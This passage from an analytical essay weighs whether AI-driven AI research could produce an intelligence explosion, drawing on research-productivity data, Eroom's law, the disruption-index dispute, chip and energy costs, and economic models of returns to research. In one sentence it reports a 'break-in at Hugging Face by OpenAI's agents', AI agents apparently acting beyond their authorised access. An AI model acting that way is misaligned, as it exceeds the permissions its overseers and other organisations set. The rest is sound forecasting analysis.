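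Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed how much weight they give to self-improvement. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their thesis would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if this happened. By July 2026, in a conference talk published in the newsletter as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement made the future unlike the past. He still did not expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work. Like Luuk, he pointed to slow experiments, such as clinical trials that often take ten to fifteen years.

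In the talk, Narayanan also reported that employment had grown among radiologists and stayed roughly stable among translators, although AI translation had come close to human quality nearly a decade earlier. Job losses had not reached the scale needed to cause the collapse in demand that Ford predicted.

Slow adoption of a technology does not delay its misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can use a new capability without retraining a workforce or satisfying a regulator. This is in slight tension with their general optimism, because it implies that some harms could arrive well before most of the benefits. It also supports the view that harm slows progress, which depends on the harm coming early.

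### When harm would be enough

An accident can slow the transition only if it happens early enough, and how early depends on how long the transition takes. If an accident serious enough to change policy happens about once every ten years, the chance of at least one is 86 per cent over a twenty-year transition but 18 per cent over a two-year one. Even if one did happen within the two years, lawmakers might not respond before the transition was over. The argument is therefore stronger against Kurzweil's gradual curve than against Good's explosion. Faster change might make accidents more frequent, but they would have to become ten times as frequent for one to be as likely in two years as in twenty.

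Harm leads to restriction only if people also trace it to the technology. Perrow noted that investigators blame most accidents on operators, which protects the machine's reputation. A gradual harm with many causes is even harder to trace. But people can also blame a technology for something it did not do, and if voters believe the accusation, it can slow progress as much as a true one would. Narayanan says that whenever his team examined a company that attributed layoffs to AI, the company was under financial pressure and found AI a convenient excuse. He also warns of a growing political backlash against AI.

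The hardest condition to meet is that the harm must spur action by people who can work together. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of the essay discussed earlier, argued that the competitive advantage of automation, both military and economic, would make a ban fail even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He similarly argued that built-in safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

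Fear of harm may not be enough to make companies stop their research. Suppose four companies each gain 10 by continuing, and each company's research does 20 in damage, split equally among all four. A company that continues gains 10 and suffers 5 from its own work, so it is better off continuing whatever the others do. If all four continue, each gains 10 and suffers 20, which leaves them worse off than if they had all stopped. Even a company that foresees this outcome has no reason to stop alone.

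Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to Vinge is roughly that if a law made each company pay for all the damage it caused, continuing would cost it 20 to gain 10, and it would stop. They say that companies in mining, meatpacking and early aviation commonly raced to cut corners on safety until regulators made them bear the costs. They add that the self-driving companies Cruise and Uber fell behind partly because of their poor safety records, so competition can reward caution.

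The answer is convincing where one government has authority over all the competitors. It does not cover rival states, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, where Vinge's argument is most persuasive. Their later essay strengthens Vinge's argument. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and they think rival states can match the most advanced systems within months. However, Vinge's argument is about a complete ban, and a slowdown requires less agreement. A government that fears its own AI systems has a reason to test them more carefully even if its rivals do not.

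Laboratories that build AI can also easily avoid limits on public adoption if they are its most important users. No hospital or transport regulator has to approve a system that writes code for its own developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that automation would expand the effective workforce of each leading laboratory from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Smith also quotes a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. That estimate relies on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on data outsiders cannot check.

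Narayanan and Kapoor reply that harm arises when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so what happens inside a laboratory matters less. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is hard to reconcile with that distinction. Their reply also concerns how quickly AI changes the world, whereas Good's argument concerns how quickly AI improves. An intelligence explosion could be under way in a laboratory while most offices were still working out how to use the previous year's chatbots. The laboratory would still need chips, electricity and money from outside, and it would lose some of that money if the public stopped buying its products.

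## Whether progress is becoming more expensive: chips, drugs and electricity

Computer chips have improved at a fairly steady rate for half a century, but far more people now work on improving them. Growing demand for resources slows progress only when it can no longer be met. When that happens depends on how fast the demand grows and how much more labour, money and electricity the world can supply.

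### Research effort and research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Jones is the economist who calculated how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. He and his colleagues measure effort as the number of skilled researchers a field's research budget could hire. If ten researchers once improved a product by 5 per cent a year, and it now takes twenty to do the same, research productivity has halved, even though the product is improving as fast as before.

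This is roughly what happened with chips. From 1971 to 2014, the research effort behind each two-year doubling rose eighteenfold, the figure Thorstad used against Bostrom. Over some twenty-one doublings, that means each one needed on average about 14 per cent more effort than the last.

If the industry had never hired those extra researchers, the first doubling of density would still have taken two years, but each later one would have taken longer, reaching about eight years by 2014. Density would have risen a little over a thousandfold instead of about three-millionfold.

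The other fields in the paper show the same decline at different speeds.

| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years for it to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 |
| American farming | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 19 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 |
| Whole American economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 14 |

Research on better maize and soybean seed rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept growing at about the same rate. In medicine, each clinical trial for cancer was associated with more than eight extra years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one in 2006. Across the American economy, research effort has risen about twenty-three-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has fallen by almost half.

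Chips are closer to the best case than the worst, even though they look worst by yearly rates. Chip research lost productivity quickly because chips improved so quickly. By the paper's estimates, doubling the productivity of the whole economy makes further research about nine times less effective, whereas doubling the density of a chip makes it only about an eighth less effective. Anyone who generalises from computing to all technology, as Kurzweil did in 2001, therefore starts from an unusually favourable field.

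### Whether ideas are the thing that got harder

Economists and other writers dispute this explanation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists several of their reasons, including that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce and that the measurements are flawed. It also notes that other researchers have criticised these arguments.

The blog Nintil points out that including Intel sharply lowers the result for semiconductor productivity, and asks whether ideas became harder to find or Intel became worse at finding them. A decline at Intel could explain part of the fall in that industry, but it is unlikely that maize breeders and cancer researchers also became worse at their jobs in the same decades. An essay in the magazine Asterisk questions the argument's basic assumption that productivity growth depends directly on the number of researchers.

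The most substantial challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed the patents of American firms over forty-five years. It found that firms now obtain more patents for each unit of research. Firms whose patents grow faster also tend to raise their output per worker faster, and that link has stayed fairly steady. The growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined. On this evidence, the problem lies somewhere between producing ideas and turning them into economic growth, perhaps because competition has weakened or good methods spread more slowly between firms.

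A patent is an imperfect measure of an idea, because a company can divide one invention among several patents. An earlier version of the study partly answers this objection, since it found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents either. But even a high-quality patent doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. In the chip example, output is the number of transistors on a chip rather than an estimate based on patents or sales, so the criticism doesn't apply to the eighteenfold rise in effort.

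How much AI could contribute to growth depends partly on who is right. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that if Bloom and his colleagues are right, a large supply of artificial researchers is what the economy needs. If Fort and her colleagues are right, those researchers could produce many inventions without a proportionate increase in economic growth. An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would still be possible in that case, because a laboratory can use its own ideas without waiting for other firms to adopt them.

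### New drugs per dollar

Drug companies have done much worse than chipmakers. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues counted the new drugs approved in the United States for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, they found that the number had halved about every nine years since 1950, which amounts to a hundredfold fall over sixty years. Scannell's team called the pattern Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

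This decline is faster than the one in the table, where research productivity in drugs halves every twenty years. Bloom and his colleagues divide spending by researchers' wages, which have risen faster than other prices. Their figures also start in 1970 and continue past 2010, when the decline eased.

The record is awkward for accelerationists because the tools improved enormously while the results got worse. In a later essay for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Scannell compares the falling cost of research tools with Moore's law and notes that DNA sequencing improved even faster than chips did. Kurzweil's favourite example outside computing is the Human Genome Project, in which sequencing improved exponentially, but the cost of the drugs that sequencing was supposed to help produce rose exponentially.

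Scannell and his colleagues proposed four main causes, and only some of them involve a shortage of easy discoveries. They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. It would be hard to sell a new pop song if every Beatles record were free and people never tired of them, and a new ulcer drug similarly has to compete with effective old ones that cost pennies. This would make drug development harder even if promising ideas were unlimited.

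They also blamed cautious regulators, who add a requirement after each safety failure and seldom remove one. This fits the view that harm slows progress, because the rules follow from injuries such as those that the drug thalidomide caused in the womb. Another cause they gave was free spending. The first company to reach the market could earn so much that managers hired more people and worried about efficiency later. The last cause was that companies came to rely on choosing a single molecular target and testing vast numbers of compounds against it. This is cheap for each compound but often fails to predict what will help a patient.

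Researchers can abandon bad methods and governments can repeal rules, so Eroom's law is weaker evidence of diminishing returns in Chalmers's structural sense than the steepness of the decline suggests. It is better evidence that, over sixty years, an industry can spend far more and use far better tools yet get less for each dollar.

The decline in drug approvals per dollar of research stopped in about 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), which Scannell co-wrote, found that approvals per dollar had risen somewhat since then. The US Food and Drug Administration approved about twenty-three new drugs a year between 2001 and 2010, and about forty-six a year between 2015 and 2024. Research budgets also grew a good deal, so approvals per dollar rose much less. Companies had better genetic evidence about which targets matter in a disease, and they had turned towards rare diseases and particular kinds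 of cancer, for which regulators accept smaller trials. A drug for a few thousand patients counts the same as one for millions, so part of the recovery reflects a change in what companies make.

AI has so far changed the early stages of drug development most. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of molecules discovered with AI passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, a rate well above the usual one. About 40 per cent succeeded in the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and this is similar to the usual rate. One of the most advanced candidates is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both its target and the molecule. In a trial of seventy-one patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo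 lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. At the end of 2025, regulators had not yet approved any drug discovered by AI in this sense.

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, applies an argument like Luuk's to cancer in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times. He concedes that intelligence might improve the success rate, but says researchers would still have to wait for experiments on living bodies.

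Mukunda's concession is larger than he makes it sound. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and companies have to recover the cost of the failures from the successes. If one drug in five succeeded instead of one in ten, the cost of trials for each approved drug would roughly halve. If AI instead halved the cost of finding the molecules, the total would fall by only a sixth, assuming that stage made up a third of the budget. Scannell and Jim Bosley similarly calculated in 2016 that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts the effect on patients can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in the number of compounds tested. Mukunda is still right about how long the process takes, since even a well-chosen drug has to go through years of trials.

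### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Another body of evidence concerns what discoveries do to the work that came before them. Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, examined 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. Their study, which *Nature* published in January 2023, uses a measure called the CD index. For any paper, let *a* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is then

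(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

If ten later papers cite a paper alone, five cite it together with its sources, and thirty-five cite only the sources, it scores (10 − 5)/50, or 0.1. A paper scores close to 1 if it makes its predecessors obsolete, because people stop citing the older work, and closer to −1 if it builds on them. The average score fell by more than 90 per cent for papers in every broad field between 1945 and 2010, and by between 79 and 92 per cent for patents from 1980 to 2010.

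A paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, since *b* and *c* are both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such papers produced the decline. The papers usually did have references, but the databases had lost them, and had lost more from older papers. The critics checked a hundred of these papers by hand and found references in ninety-three. A fault in the plotting software had also left these papers out of some of the original charts.

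*Nature* published their criticism in August 2026, nearly three years after they submitted it. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Holst works, correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline, although the researchers do not conclude that science is becoming more disruptive. They gave the published comment a milder title than the 2024 preprint, claiming only that faults in the data "can partially drive" the decline.

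Park and his colleagues replied in *Nature* on the same day. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), an earlier version of their reply, argues that the critics' own data were worse. About a fifth of the works that Park's team could classify in the critics' sample were not research, and the entries without references included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several children's books by Dr. Seuss. The original study's database contained forty-eight of the hundred papers that the critics had checked, and it had the references for forty-five of those.

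Park and his colleagues then applied the critics' statistical model to their original data, and the index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, describes this as equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate, which is a fair comparison because those papers average 0.040 and 0.131. But the 2023 study had reported falls of 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences before any adjustment, and the adjusted fall is only about a fifth as large. Park and his colleagues also stress that the result is statistically significant, but this means little because almost any difference would be significant in a sample of more than twenty-two million papers. Both sides seem to be partly right. Most of the drop in the original charts apparently did not reflect a change in science, but a real and much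 smaller decline probably remains.

Other critics think the index can fall even when papers are no less original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point to the growing number of citations in the literature. Longer reference lists push *c* up and the score towards zero. In the example above, if the number of papers that cite only the sources rose from thirty-five to eighty-five, the score would halve, although the paper itself would not have changed. Park and his colleagues answer that nearly a hundred studies have found a decline, some without using citations. Not all of these studies are independent of the original team, since *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a list of this literature, includes a 2017 analysis of 2.9 million patents by Funk himself and Jason Owen-Smith.

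The number of breakthroughs matters more to the cost of progress than their share of all papers. Kozlov, reporting on the original study for *Nature*, noted that the number of highly disruptive papers had stayed about the same while their share fell. The world employed far more scientists in 2010 than in 1945, so a constant number of breakthroughs would mean that each one took many more scientists, as Bloom and his colleagues would expect. By contrast, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that, after correction for missing citations, the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

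Disruption is also a poor measure of speed. Chip engineers spent forty years refining the same basic device, and although this kind of work scores low on the index, it produced one of the fastest sustained improvements in the history of technology.

### Heat, factories and electricity

Better computing has required an eighteenfold rise in research effort, and some of the old ways of improving chips have also run out. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. Intel raised it from 60 million in 1993 to 3.8 billion in 2004, but twenty years later its fastest desktop chip reached only 6.2 billion. At the earlier rate, clock speed would have risen more than a thousandfold over those twenty years.

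Heat limited how fast a chip's clock could run. Until about 2005, engineers could lower the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, so a denser chip gave off no more heat for its size. But below a certain voltage, a transistor leaks current even when it is switched off. Once the voltage could not fall much further, a faster clock would have overheated the chip. Manufacturers instead put many processors side by side, which suits AI because its calculations divide easily into parts that can run at the same time. This does little for a program whose steps have to follow one another. Kurzweil expects a new method to take over when an old one is exhausted, and parallel processing did so only for work that can be divided in this way.

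Chip factories have become more expensive too. According to an old industry rule named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a factory doubles every four years. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, planned to spend $12 billion on one factory in Arizona. By 2024 it was planning three for $65 billion, and in 2025 it raised the total to $165 billion for a larger complex. More than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips at the start of the century, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to do so.

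Transistors can become cheaper even as the factories that make them become more expensive. If the cost of a factory doubles in four years while the number of transistors on each chip quadruples, a factory that produces the same number of chips makes each transistor at half the cost. The greater risk comes from the size of the investment. A company that must spend tens of billions of dollars before it sells anything needs a very large market, and when only three companies can afford to do so, one war or bankruptcy could delay everyone who depends on them.

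The data centres that house the chips also need a great deal of electricity. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan's total consumption. That is growth of nearly 15 per cent a year. The figures cover all data centres, including those that store email and stream films, but the agency expected AI to be the main reason for the growth.

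Worldwide, 945 terawatt-hours is manageable, at a little under 3 per cent of expected consumption. Supplying it locally is harder, because companies build data centres in clusters and can finish one in two or three years, while a new power line may take much longer. Some governments have responded by limiting building, which a later section covers. Better chips offset part of the demand. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the amount of calculation leading AI chips do per unit of electricity rises by about 40 per cent a year. If that continued and electricity use grew by 15 per cent a year, total computation could grow by about 60 per cent a year.

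Spending has grown faster than electricity use. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect roughly $760 billion in capital spending in 2026, according to the Korea Times, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%..." (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of this spending is on AI, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

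Mukunda compares this with the Manhattan Project, which cost almost $2 billion. About 4 per cent of that went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, and 80 per cent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. He concludes that brilliant thinking was the cheap part and that the same will hold for AI. The comparison works for goals that need heavy industry, but less well for AI itself, because much of the heavy spending there buys the machines that do the thinking.

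### Cheap copies and expensive firsts

Whether AI is becoming cheaper or more expensive depends on what is measured. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using models as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The price of processing a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models work with, fell more than 280-fold, from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024.

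Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. They put the cost for GPT-4, from 2023, at about $40 million. At the same growth rate, the largest run would cost about $1.3 billion in 2027.

Better algorithms and chips drive both trends. They make it cheaper to repeat what a laboratory did last year, and the leading companies put the savings, along with new money, into larger projects. The next advance may still be expensive. A company may spend 2.4 times as much because each step has become harder or because it has decided to take a bigger step, so rising spending at the frontier doesn't show that returns have collapsed. Bloom and his colleagues could separate these explanations for chips because they had an agreed measure of progress,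 which AI lacks despite its many benchmarks.

The dangers that Joy and Bostrom fear depend more on the cost of reproducing an existing ability than on the cost of building the most advanced systems. If the cost of building a system with a given ability fell fourfold each year, a dangerous ability that takes a $100 million training run today would cost about $1.6 million in three years and less than $100,000 in five. The high cost of the most advanced systems therefore protects people from misuse by small groups only until that cost falls.

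### Whether the inputs can keep growing

None of this evidence rules out steady exponential growth. Research productivity in chips fell to an eighteenth of its former level, but chip density kept doubling on schedule because research effort rose by about 7 per cent a year. An accelerationist can therefore accept all of Bloom and his colleagues' findings, but still needs a reason to think that research effort can keep growing and, for a singularity, that it can grow faster than before.

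The number of researchers cannot grow indefinitely. Roughly one American worker in a hundred is a researcher. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, and all of the growth comes from hiring, the entire workforce would be doing research in a little over a century. Growth would have to stop long before then, because other essential work, such as farming, still needs workers. China and India have added large numbers of scientists and can add many more, which postpones the limit. But birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and under the equation that Bloom and his colleagues use, progress keeps slowing down if the number of researchers stays constant.

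At its present rate of growth, spending would reach a limit before electricity use would. If the four companies' capital spending kept growing as fast as it did between 2025 and 2026, it would reach about $31 trillion in 2032, roughly the output of the United States in 2025. It will slow before then. If data centres' electricity use grew by 15 per cent a year, it would match the whole world's current use in about 2055. These are extrapolations rather than forecasts, and a field can improve a great deal before its inputs level off.

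Kurzweil answers that cheaper computing attracts new customers, whose spending pays for the next advance. That has been true for decades. But he reported that spending on information technology grew by 18 per cent a year, while the economy grows by only a few per cent. At those rates the spending would eventually exceed the whole economy, so it can keep growing that fast only if the technology makes the economy grow much faster too. Gordon's figures show no sign that computers had this effect before AI.

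AI could increase the supply of researchers more easily than the supply of dollars or electricity. A laboratory whose AI systems can do research could add researchers in minutes by running more copies, whereas raising and educating a scientist takes twenty-five years. Each software improvement would also let the same chips run more or better researchers. Whether this supply could grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of the work depends on the returns to AI research, which cannot be measured directly from the history of chips and drugs.

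## Whether AI that does AI research can outrun diminishing returns

The supply of artificial researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, so ten trillion would cover a day's work by about twenty million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that a system as capable as a human expert would need no more computing power than present systems do.

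Even a workforce of that size could keep progress accelerating only if its output grew faster than the difficulty of the work.

### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *R* for the research effort that goes into improving it. Economists who study innovation often assume that

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling them makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same effort halves each time *A* doubles.

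As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, better software increases *R* directly. For example, software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. If *R* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, so everything depends on the ratio

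*r* = λ/β

This ratio is the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, holds steady if *r* is 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of *A* takes if β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 6.9 |
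| Tenth | 78 | 12 | 3.4 |
| First ten together | 363 | 120 | 70 |

If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 0.7, each later doubling takes about 23 per cent longer than the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes thirty years. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last, so even an endless series of doublings would take only 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 93 months. But after two doublings, the case with the higher *r* is only about four months ahead, so the early years of an explosion would be hard to tell from a process that was about to fade.

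The ratio of λ to β, *r*, determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how sharply. If λ were 0.6 and β 0.5, *r* would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take only 7 per cent less time than the last.

Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply a β of about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the whole American economy. With λ at 1, the loop would keep accelerating in the first case and die out in the second. But their measure of research effort includes spending on equipment, so *r* would be lower than these figures suggest if a laboratory added artificial researchers without adding chips.

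Capability could become infinite at a definite date only if successive rounds of improvement multiplied it without limit and the times they took added up to a finite total. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the time between rounds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If training a new system always took at least a month, a hundred rounds would take at least a hundred months, and capability could not become infinite on any date. It could still outgrow every exponential if each round brought a larger proportional gain than the one before. Training a leading system can now take three months or more, although companies can also improve existing systems between training runs.

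### Estimates from the history of AI research

Chan and colleagues take their figures for *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI with the number of researchers and arrived at central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take about 24 per cent less time than the last. Software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all the research and the first doubling took that long, progress would be ten times as fast after about seventeen months.

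Under the same formula, infinitely many further doublings would occur in the next two months, so the formula must stop holding soon after that point, if not before. Chan and his co-authors agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. They also note that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, not on the rates an intelligence explosion would involve.

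The estimates are very uncertain even before that. The 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the first two include values at which progress would fade.

The average for λ is also suspiciously high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as though they never duplicated one another's work. A likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the research workforce, and some of the progress attributed to researchers came from the extra chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large models much more than small ones, so without larger computers it would have seemed a minor invention. Other economists who use this equation assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be just below 1 and the predicted acceleration would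 disappear.

Ho and Whitfill measure effort by counting the different authors who published in a subfield, which could bias their estimate of *r* in either direction. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better ways of using tools. Including them might raise *r*.

### Better researchers or more of them

The equation also treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

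Making AI cheaper to run and expanding the range of tasks it can do cannot substitute for each other. If AI becomes cheaper to run but can't do any new tasks, the tasks left to humans limit the overall pace of research. If it can do new tasks but is no cheaper to run, the same chips have to be divided among more tasks. Tadepalli therefore finds that an explosion requires returns above 1 for both kinds of progress.

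Thorstad's rule is that speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times faster. This assumes that no task can compensate for another. In Tadepalli's model, tasks can partly compensate for each other, as when good analysis makes up for a mediocre experiment. The table shows the maximum increase in research output in each case if AI did an unlimited amount of its share of the tasks and people did the rest.

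| Share of tasks AI can do | No task can compensate for another | Tadepalli's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |

The ceiling rises steeply as the human share shrinks, so on his assumption an explosion doesn't require fully automated research. The ceiling's height depends heavily on how well more work on one task can make up for less work on another. Nobody has measured this directly for the mix of tasks in a modern AI laboratory.

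Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. That length has doubled every four to seven months. He estimates the returns for capability at 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and those for efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

When Tadepalli ran simulations that drew each quantity at random from its plausible range, 49 per cent ended in an explosion. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ tenfold. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates ended in an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

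### Computing power for experiments

An AI system with an idea for a better training method still needs chips to test it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how far extra thought can replace extra computing. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with enough researchers can manage with few experiments by designing and choosing them better. If it is below 1, extra researchers become less and less useful unless the laboratory also gets more chips.

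In the first case, an explosion still depends on whether *r* exceeds 1. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many artificial researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu point out that in that case progress could explode with a constant number of human researchers and no automation, which they find fairly implausible.

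In the borderline case, where σ is exactly 1, a partial need for computing raises the value of *r* required for an explosion. If chips and researchers contribute equally, doubling the researchers alone increases effective effort by only about 41 per cent. An explosion then requires *r* to exceed 2, which is above all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per employee, that suggests the two can replace each other. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1.

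The result reversed when they assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Such experiments become more expensive as the models grow, even while computing gets cheaper. Their estimate of σ was then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

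Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only twenty-seven observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of full-sized experiments a company can run, but the second estimate depends on that number. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

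More efficient software does not automatically remove the limit. An advance that halves the computing needed for an experiment also halves the computing needed to train a model of a given quality. The company may then use the freed computing to train a more capable model, and full-sized experiments will need as much computing as before. Laboratories can avoid this only if small experiments predict what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues note that some small experiments already do, because researchers have found regular patterns in how models improve with size. Better prediction methods might make this possible for more experiments, but other ideas may still fail when scaled up.

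Training data could become another bottleneck. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may be unable to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, developers partly avoid the shortage by letting a model attempt problems and learn from whether its answers pass an automatic check. This may also work for much AI research, since a program can measure whether a change made a model better. It is less promising for biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. An explosion could therefore improve AI greatly in some fields and only a little in others, which Chalmers would have called a correlation obstacle.

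### How strong the loop is now

Ho and Whitfill's values of *r* apply to a world in which AI does all AI research, but people still do or direct much of it. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

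In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues cite the paper for the view that productivity gains from AI have not reached that threshold but are probably getting close with the newest systems.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that the threshold is much further away, and that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now to reach it. His evidence includes OpenAI's internal tests on real research tasks, whose results he reads as flat. Chan and his co-authors expect much faster automation than Naam does, but they also report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

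Naam's figure may be compatible with the estimates of *r*. Suppose that doubling software quality currently multiplies research effort by 2^*s*, where *s* would be 1 under full automation. Acceleration can sustain itself only if *s* exceeds 1/*r*, which is between about 0.5 and 0.8 for Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If the loop is five to ten times too weak by this measure, doubling software quality now raises research effort by only about 4 to 12 per cent. Naam could then be right about the present even if Chan and his co-authors are right about what happens after automation. They would still disagree about how quickly *s* will rise.

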